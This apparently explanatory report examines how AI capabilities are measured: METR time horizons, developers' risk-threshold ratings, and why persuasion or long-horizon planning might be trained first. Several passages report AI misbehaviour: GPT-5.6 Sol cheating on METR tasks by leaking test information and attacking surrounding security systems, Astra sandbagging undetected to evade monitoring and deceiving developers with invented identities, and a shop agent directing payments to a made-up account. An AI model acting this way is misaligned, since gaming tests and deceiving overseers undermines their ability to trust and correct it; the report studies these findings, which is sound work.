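METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of computer tasks as quickly as they can, and records their times. These professionals have about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which suits times that vary widely. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, the researchers use an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

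The researchers then connect the model to tools and run it six times on each task, with limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. A program scores every attempt, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, they fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of task length is an equal step, whether from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten.

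If t is the length of the task and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)</sup>)

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long as the 80% horizon, a difference of 3.42 doublings. On a logistic curve, each doubling multiplies the odds by the same factor f, so 4 × f<sup>3.42</sup> = 1, and f is about 0.67. Each doubling of task length therefore cut the odds of success by about a third, which corresponds to a β of about 0.41. By the same formula, Opus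 4.5 would complete 40% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, and its 90% horizon would be about seven minutes.

This slope is gentler than it would be if an agent made fatal mistakes at a constant rate per minute of work. In that case, its chance of success would halve with every additional 289 minutes, and its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes instead of 27. Opus 4.5 failed too many short tasks and finished too many long ones to fit a constant rate, so much of the outcome must depend on something other than length. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent works well for four hours and then starts to fail. METR found a similar pattern in GPT-5 on tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

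### How fast the horizon has grown

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | METR's March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | Not included |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | Not included |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | Not included |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | Not included |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | Not included |
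| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Included |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Included |

The first five figures come from Time Horizon 1.1, a revision that METR published in January 2026, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the curve-fitting that discourages extreme results, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes on the original tasks to 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger set. After the correction it was three hours, according to Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

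METR's best-known result is that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The January revision left the long-run doubling time at 196 days, but found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. At these rates, the horizon grows by a factor of about 4, 7 or 17 each year. All three estimates predate the correction, which probably lengthens the shorter doubling times a little because it lowered the most recent horizon estimates.

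Which doubling time to use depends on whether progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration on three of the measures it examined, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in areas where answers are harder to check.

Part of the acceleration may also come from using task length as the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks with data from 26 AI systems, without assuming that every doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes,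 so the trend since 2024 begins in the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult. This doesn't explain the growth from one hour to twelve.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time, but it does shift forecast dates. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or roughly five months if horizons double every four months. A larger worry is that METR may have given its harder tasks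 to stronger people, which could distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### Why measurements have reached a ceiling

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need many tasks that it fails. By early 2026, METR was running out of them. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours on this task set unreliable, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview shows little more than that the model reached the top of the scale.

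Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had human times for five of those, and the other 26 times are estimates. Timing people on longer tasks is slow and expensive. Having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of their time, not counting the time needed to design the tasks.

Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run with the same standard agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

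Neither figure measures capability well. A run in which the model cheats shows its propensity to cheat under those instructions, and perhaps some skill at hacking, but not whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure treats the model as unable to do so. METR adds that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats, so two laboratories could get different horizons for the same model even if they score cheating the same way.

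METR published updated measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. Both accounts are second-hand, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, but they suggest that growth continued beyond the old ceiling.

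### What a software horizon leaves out of planning

The researcher Ajeya Cotra has made forecasts about AI systems organising parties and weddings. Planning a wedding takes several abilities. The planner has to know that the venue comes before the invitations, and then complete a few hundred small tasks, many of which depend on earlier ones, without missing any. When the caterer cancels and the two families fall out over the guest list, she has to change the plan and persuade everyone to accept the new one. A model that can write an excellent checklist may still be unable to complete it, and one that can complete it alone may struggle once other people are involved.

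METR's tasks mostly test whether an agent can carry out a plan reliably. The agent gets no credit for a good plan that it fails to complete. Each task also has to be a single connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The agent has to revise its plans during such a task, but in response to a computer, which gives quick and consistent feedback.

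The horizon also measures labour rather than elapsed time. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, so an agent might complete a 12-hour task in an afternoon. Barnes's planner has to act over months, and it may spend much of that time waiting for a supplier to reply, a season to change or a rival to make a mistake. An agent could do a month's worth of programming in a few days without having to keep track of a plan for a month.

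Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the measure using METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, whether as partners or competitors. Few require the agent to use a scarce resource carefully, and few attach severe consequences to a mistake. Because a program has to score the answers, the tasks also leave little room for judgement about what counts as a good result. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That conclusion is too strong, since an agent that can't finish a day's debugging is unlikely to manage a months-long project that includes debugging. But general planning requires more than a long software horizon.

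Choosing a worthwhile plan is another skill, and METR's November update included some tests of it. In one, METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tests concern AI research and provide little direct evidence about running a business or an election campaign. They do show that models that can finish a week's work specified by someone else are still poor at deciding what work to do.

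METR had already begun to rely less on the single number. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten working days and chose five tasks. One was a limited-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another was assessing a set of conceptual arguments.

### Work inside AI companies

AI companies now publish figures on tasks their own researchers need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

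These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. If the two groups are treated as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the formula above gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than on METR's tests. Both horizons are far shorter than the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's researchers may not have used the same model throughout, and a curve based on only two points is unreliable.

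The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, at about nine minutes for Google's internal work and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faults in the agents' tools. On METR's chart, by comparison, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of four hours. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's trend had implied.

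The task length that agents can complete 50% of the time can grow faster than the length they can complete 80% of the time. In March, doubling the length of a task roughly halved the odds that OpenAI's agents would succeed, and in October it cut them by a little over a third. The agents had improved most on long tasks but still failed a fair number of short ones. The 80% figure is more useful to someone who wants to delegate work without checking it. An operator who can run an agent ten times and keep the best result may care more about the 50% figure.

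Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates exceed the real horizons by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. These factors are approximate because he derives the estimates from a general index of AI capability rather than from METR tests of the same models. Part of the gap also comes from how task length is measured. METR's testers come to each task without background, like a new employee or a freelancer, and Naam notes that a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. If specialists were ten times faster, messier work and other causes would account for the remaining factor of three or four.

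Success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. Work with people wasn't always harder than programming. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure. The communication tasks probably involved more drafting and summarising than negotiating, so the 69% figure is weak evidence of how well agents would carry out plans that other people might resist.

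### Using a computer and running a shop

In 2025, METR compared horizons in several fields outside its usual tasks and reported similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

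One of the tests behind that result was OSWorld, in which an agent uses ordinary desktop programs by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Agents have since improved quickly. In March 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version, slightly above the 72% that people scored on the original. However, most of these tasks take a person only a few minutes, so a high score shows that an agent can handle the tools of office work but not whether it can pursue a goal with them for weeks.

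Vending-Bench, by the AI testing company Andon Labs, comes closer to that. An agent runs a simulated vending machine by finding suppliers, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each job is easy, but it is hard to keep doing them sensibly over a long period. In the first edition, from February 2025, the best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that collapsed. An agent might misread a delivery date, conclude that its stock had gone missing, and respond in increasingly strange ways for the rest of the run. These collapses did not coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so forgetting is probably not the main cause.

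In November 2025 Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year and adds late deliveries, refund requests and suppliers who try to overcharge. Agents start with $500. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000. Both stayed in business for the year but made far less than the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn. The customers and suppliers are still simulated, so a model may learn what the simulator rewards.

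In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had AI models run a real shop in Anthropic's office. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed the shop for about a month in 2025 and lost money. It sold goods below cost, let employees talk it into discounts, and told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. For the second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools for tracking stock and customers, and added another agent as a manager. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to simple procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The manager agent helped less because it approved most requests for lenient treatment.

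Employees could still talk the newer agents into bad deals. Software tests don't reveal this weakness because nobody in them is trying to persuade the agent. The weakness also makes planning harder to separate from persuasion, because an agent that pursues a plan among people has to avoid being talked out of it.

### Which way the tests are likely to be wrong

Project Vend's second phase supports the view that tests can understate what models can do. The models were newer, but the tools and procedures also contributed to the improvement, and a test that uses basic agent software would miss that contribution. When METR compared two software set-ups on its original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with one and 78 with the other. A test with a tight budget can also understate capability. At list prices, the OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of agents a day in October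 2026, and such a test can't show what agents can do with that much computing. METR checks whether models have run out of budget, which reduces this concern for its figures.

METR may also underestimate how long its tasks take people. It averages only successful human attempts, so a task that half the testers failed can have the same recorded length as one that everyone finished. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

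The evidence that the tests overstate planning ability suggests larger errors than the evidence that they understate it. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when researchers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Code can pass every test and still be unusable because it lacks documentation or doesn't fit the rest of a project. Such defects could accumulate over a long plan, since later steps build on earlier ones and the agent has no automatic test to show which earlier steps were sound. The gaps between METR's results and real work, or between software and computer use, have been factors of ten or more, while the measured effects of scaffolding and timing have been well under a factor of two.

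How much this matters for an order forecast depends on the planning milestone. METR's horizon is close to the right measure for a months-long software project with no one to persuade, provided that people rather than programs judge the result. Barnes's milestone requires general plans across different domains. If horizons in the hardest of those domains were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, as they were for computer use in 2025, they would be five to seven doublings behind. At four months per doubling, the general milestone would be reached about two years after the software one. A forecast that persuasion comes a year before planning could then be wrong for one milestone and right for the other.

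## Which risk thresholds have been reached first

AI developers with safety policies test their major models for dangerous capabilities and report when a capability reaches a risk threshold, a level at which the policy requires extra safeguards. OpenAI has published such ratings since 2024, and at first they covered persuasion, biology, cyber and autonomy. Persuasion was the first of the four to rise above the lowest level. OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in April 2025, so its ratings don't cover how that capability developed afterward.

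### How four categories reached Medium

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates to 18 December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Model autonomy covered a system's ability to copy itself, improve itself or acquire resources without supervision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in every category. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating was Medium or below once safeguards were in place.

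The earliest published ratings are in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (8 August 2024). OpenAI rated persuasion "borderline medium" and the other three categories Low.

OpenAI judged that GPT-4o had marginally crossed the threshold for Medium risk in text persuasion, which it had set in advance. It compared the model's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The AI material was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. The model's rating for voice persuasion stayed at Low. Across more than 3,800 survey participants, GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the effect of clips recorded by people, and its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of human ones. A week later, both AI effects were close to zero.

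The same model was much further from being dangerous in the other categories. It solved 19% of hacking puzzles set for secondary-school students and 1% of those set for professionals, and it failed all 100 attempts at tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources.

Biology reached Medium in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. In December, OpenAI (2024) published the system card for the full o1 with the same ratings, Medium for persuasion and biology and Low for cyber and autonomy. The company found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Biologists with doctorates compared human experts' answers with those of a version of o1 without the final safety training, and judged the model's answers more accurate in 75% of comparisons. OpenAI considered the risk limited because such experts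 already know a great deal and novices would still lack the hands-on laboratory skills.

Autonomy came next, in January 2025, when OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium because it was better than earlier models at coding and research engineering. It still did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research. Cyber was last. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published on 25 February, describes the first model rated Medium for cyber, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI also rated it Medium in the other three categories.

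| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | August 2024 (GPT-4o) | Not rated after April 2025 | Not rated after April 2025 |
| Biology and chemistry | September 2024 (o1-preview) | July 2025 (ChatGPT agent), as a precaution | Not reached by GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |
| Model autonomy | January 2025 (o3-mini) | Not rated after April 2025 | Not rated after April 2025 |
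| Cybersecurity | February 2025 (deep research) | February 2026 (GPT-5.3-Codex), as a precaution | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) |

Persuasion led biology by a little over a month going by the dates of the ratings, or by about four months going by the models' release dates, because GPT-4o came out in May. This lead depends on where OpenAI set the threshold. If the company had required GPT-4o to beat professional writers on average, persuasion would have stayed at Low in August and biology might have been first.

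The table also shows that an early lead may not predict which category reaches higher thresholds first. Cyber was the last category to reach Medium but the first to reach Critical. Biology reached Medium about five months before cyber and High about seven months before it, yet was still at High when cyber reached Critical. A forecast that extended the early 2025 order to more dangerous levels would therefore have been wrong.

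### High and Critical

In the deep research card, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would count as High, and that it expected them to reach that level soon. In April 2025 OpenAI found that o3 and o4-mini had not reached High in any category it tracked. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other software, as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could give a novice this kind of help.

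Anthropic had taken a similar step in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a comparable level. Anthropic now calls the level for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1. The two companies reached similar conclusions about biology within two months of each other, using different tests and policies. Both reported that they couldn't rule out a danger, not that they had demonstrated one.

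OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026, again as a precaution. In August it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its next model, Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical in cyber if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given only a broad goal.

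The evidence for Astra was much more direct than for the High ratings. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into the training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two unreported flaws. In sessions led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the host computer, and combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control of it.

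These ratings describe what a model can do rather than what it tends to do, and a more capable model can misbehave less often. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests. Astra, the more capable hacker, never did.

Models appear to be further from the thresholds for AI research. Under OpenAI's current policy, a model reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every researcher at the company a high-performing mid-career assistant. The Critical threshold is fully automated research or roughly a fivefold speed-up between generations of models. Anthropic has looked for a sustained twofold speed-up of its own AI research and has not found one. Such a speed-up is hard to measure because the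 company has to estimate how fast its research would have gone without the models. A company could therefore pass the threshold some months before it was confident enough to report it.

### How persuasion left the list

OpenAI had doubts about its persuasion ratings before it dropped them. In the deep research card, the company acknowledged that real influence campaigns depend on how content is personalised, distributed and shown to people over time, and that the campaigns it had caught often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance. Its tests measured none of these factors. It also considered deep research too slow and expensive for mass persuasion, although the system wrote "impressive structured arguments", and said it was reconsidering its approach.

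Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the tracked categories to three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It focuses on severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

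The company's stated reason, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". According to The Decoder, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The last criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, because propaganda works gradually and much of the change in opinion in the experiments described earlier had faded within a month. But an election can't easily be held again once its winner has taken office, and Barnes's companion bot is dangerous because its influence lasts. Measurability is an odd reason to exclude persuasion, because researchers can test it on thousands of consenting people, which they can't do with biological weapons.

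thezvi did not accept OpenAI's argument. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denied that this relieves the company of its own responsibility. He also pointed to the old framework's Critical threshold, under which a model would have to be able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. A system like that would surely be capable of severe harm. His argument works better for Critical than for Medium, and shows that OpenAI could have kept a high threshold while giving up the low one. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe offered a milder interpretation to Fortune (2025), suggesting that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue, or as something for its rules on how people use its models.

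OpenAI's April 2025 revision also removed the model autonomy category. The new self-improvement category covers the part of autonomy that concerns AI research, while long-range autonomy became a "research category", an area in which OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests. Long-horizon planning falls mostly under long-range autonomy. Since the revision, OpenAI has therefore had no threshold for persuasion or long-horizon planning that it could report a model as crossing.

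Google DeepMind took the opposite approach to persuasion, adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. This is narrower than persuasion, so a model that beat champion debaters by citing accurate facts would not necessarily cross it. The threshold is also harder to test for than an average change of opinion. Akbulut and colleagues measured how often Gemini 3 Pro changed people's choices about health supplements, but inferring severe harm from such a result requires assumptions about how many people a manipulator could reach and what those people would then do.

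OpenAI's list may change again. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. The company described closer monitoring, earlier safeguards and stricter controls on training, but no plan to return persuasion to the list. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, likewise deals with containing, testing and monitoring models at each stage of development.

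The Model Spec has changed more visibly. In October OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including human agency, and now asks models to help users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the new version. Unlike a threshold, a rule about how models should behave gives OpenAI no reason to measure or publish how persuasive a model could be.

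### Why the dates can mislead

The levels have the same names in every category, but they aren't necessarily equally difficult or dangerous. In persuasion, Medium meant roughly matching the persuasiveness of professional political articles, while in autonomy it meant completing well-specified coding tasks. OpenAI set each threshold separately, so a gap between two categories partly reflects how strict each threshold was.

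Some of these dates are early by an unknown amount because developers acted as a precaution. Nobody can ethically test whether a novice could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so developers have to act on indirect evidence, and a date for biology tends to mark when a company began to worry. Developers can safely test whether a model can break into a test computer, so the Critical date for cyber marks when a model demonstrated the capability.

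The amount of testing differs too. For deep research, OpenAI listed six evaluations in biology, six in autonomy and three in persuasion. Two of the persuasion tests were games in which the model tried to trick GPT-4o into giving it money or saying a particular word. The third compared its arguments with human replies in online debates. Persuasion was still rated Medium, but on quite different evidence from the surveys of people used for the original rating.

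Weak testing can also hide a capability. With basic agent software, an early version of o1 did worse than a public competitor in METR's tests. Once METR had adapted the software, the model matched people given two hours per task. Even then, METR judged that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because the model misused its tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that a newer model, Astra, could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring.

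Missing categories cause the largest distortion in the apparent order of thresholds reached. AI systems probably began to beat elite debaters in text by autumn 2025, but OpenAI no longer had a persuasion threshold by then. The lack of persuasion ratings after April 2025 is therefore not evidence that persuasion stalled.

### The order the record supports

At the more dangerous levels, the best-supported order is help with known biological threats in mid-2025, then advanced hacking in 2026, with large-scale acceleration of AI research still to come. Biology's place in this order is the least certain because it depends on precautionary decisions. The evidence is strongest for hacking, and some of it comes from outside the companies. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to full control, on a corporate network with no active defenders. In April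 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The record supports much weaker conclusions about persuasion and planning. OpenAI's models reached its Medium level for persuasion about five months before they reached it for autonomy, but the gap could easily come from where the company set the thresholds. None of the ratings corresponds to Barnes's companion bot or her months-long planner.

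Cyber results give some indirect evidence about planning, since a 32-step attack needs many dependent actions. OpenAI's account of Astra's Critical rating matches the condition about finding and exploiting flaws, which a model could meet without devising a whole campaign, so the rating is weaker evidence of planning than it seems. Notebookcheck reports a more revealing case, in which Astra tried to get malicious code accepted into a simulated software project by inventing identities to deceive the developers and making legitimate contributions to win their trust. A threshold report would list this under cyber, although it combined manipulation with a multi-stage plan.

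## How training signals affect which capability develops first

Reinforcement learning works best when a system can make many attempts and get clear feedback on each. Barnes thought it plausible, though not likely, that persuasive AI would arrive well before AI that plans over months, partly because persuasion seemed to allow more attempts and clearer feedback. Sceptics argue for the opposite order, because feedback on persuasion has to come from people, while a computer can check code and mathematics by itself.

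### Why persuasion looks easy to train

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes imagines a model practising on people in conversations that last minutes to hours. Each conversation is an episode, or one complete attempt. As soon as it ends, the trainer can ask the person what they now think and use the answer as a rough measure of whether the persuasion worked. The model can also start by imitating people who are good at persuasion, so it doesn't have to discover everything by trial and error.

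She also estimated that $100 million would pay for 5 million hours of people's time at $20 an hour, enough for 30 million ten-minute practice chats.

A budget that pays for 5 million hours of people's time covers about 30 million ten-minute chats, but only about 30,000 episodes that each take a full-time working month (about 167 hours). The longer episodes also slow learning down. If a developer hires 30,000 people for a month to hold ten-minute chats, each person can complete about 1,000, and the developer can adjust the model after every round. If each person instead takes part in one month-long episode, the developer learns the outcomes only at the end and can adjust the model once.

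Barnes's figure leaves out recruitment, computing and abandoned chats, so the real number would be lower. The comparison also assumes that people's time is the main cost in both cases, which is reasonable for an AI learning to manage staff or run a campaign. But an agent can practise a software project with nobody present, so the estimate of 30,000 episodes fits Barnes's planning milestone much better than it fits a long programming task.

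### Why long tasks teach less per attempt

Long episodes also make it harder to work out which actions led to the result (the credit assignment problem). Suppose an agent spends a month organising a conference that loses money. The cause might be the venue it chose on the second day, a speaker it forgot to chase in the third week, or a rail strike. One score at the end doesn't distinguish between them. The simplest training methods make every action in a successful attempt more likely, including mistakes that happened to do no harm, and every action in a failed attempt less likely, including good decisions.

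The longer a task is, the harder it is to detect one step's effect on the final score. Suppose an attempt has n steps, each of which contributes independently and equally to the variation in that score. The correlation between the quality of any one step and the score is then 1/√n, which is 0.32 for 10 steps and 0.03 for 1,000. The number of attempts needed to detect one step's effect grows roughly in proportion to n, so the 1,000-step task needs about 100 times as many as the 10-step task. Real tasks violate these assumptions, because some steps matter far more than others and mistakes build on one another. Still, a developer training on long tasks generally pays more for each attempt and needs more attempts.

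*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes the same pattern and treats credit assignment as the central technical problem in training models for such tasks. Reinforcement learning is inefficient even on shorter tasks. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than earlier methods did. A model gets feedback on every word it predicts in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words before getting a pass or fail result.

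Researchers have found ways to turn a single final reward into credit for individual actions. In *Self-Credit* (2026), an agent periodically summarises its work and cites the actions it considers critical. The training method compares these actions across successful and failed attempts at the same task to set how much extra credit each one gets. This method outperformed the strongest rival methods on difficult search and research questions. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty at each decision to set the mix of credit for that step and credit for the whole attempt. Its method had the highest average success rates among the methods compared in two simulated settings and needed almost no extra computation.

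These methods weaken the case for persuasion coming first, because they reduce the disadvantage of long tasks. But their test tasks are far shorter than a month, and the second method's results come from small models. Developers may also avoid month-long episodes if skills learned on tasks lasting hours carry over to longer ones.

### Why checkable work might come first

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that AI is easier to train on a task when the result is easier to verify. A sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check, while a new diet can be proposed in seconds but takes years to test. People can make checking easier by preparing an answer key for a mathematics problem or a thorough set of tests for a program, which a computer can then use to score large numbers of attempts quickly.

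Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. The table shows how they apply to short persuasion and to two kinds of planning.

| Wei's property | Ten-minute persuasion | Software project with good tests | Running a business for months |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good result is | Partly; the rating is clear, but lasting belief is not | Mostly | Partly; profit is clear, but good judgement is not |
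| Checking takes seconds | No; it takes a person's time | Usually | No |
| Many results can be checked at once | Yes, by paying more people | Yes, by using more computers | Only at great expense |
| The score closely tracks quality | No; people vary a great deal | Fairly closely | No; luck plays a large part |
| Results can be ranked by degree | Yes | Yes, by the share of tests passed | Yes |

By these criteria, software comes first, short persuasion second and general planning last. Wei's argument therefore conflicts with Barnes's only if the planning milestone is a software project.

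In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy expects rapid progress wherever a system can practise with automatic rewards, and slower progress on strategic work and on tasks that combine real-world knowledge with common sense. He counts the time people spend watching videos as a checkable goal. A developer could train a system to hold people's attention without asking them what they think, because a platform can record viewing time automatically, but it can't record changes of belief that way.

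Karpathy also requires that the system can reset the task and try again, which is difficult when the task involves people. A model can attempt the same mathematics problem a hundred times, and the trainer can compare the attempts. But a person can hear an opening argument for the first time only once, so the trainer has to compare different people, whose reactions would differ even if they heard the same argument. If people's ratings vary by a standard deviation of 20 points for reasons unrelated to the argument, a standard experiment would need about 12,500 chats to reliably detect a one-point difference between two ways of arguing. Barnes's 30 million chats would be enough for about 2,400 such comparisons. Training can use data more efficiently by learning from many replies at once, but the noise still makes each chat much less informative than a checked mathematics answer.

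Wei supports his law with the history of AI benchmarks, since most of those proposed so far were easy to check and AI has solved them. However, he also observes that tests which are hard to check rarely become popular. Benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how fast AI improves at work that is hard to check, and progress there may seem slow partly because nobody measured it.

### Whether developers could get useful feedback from people

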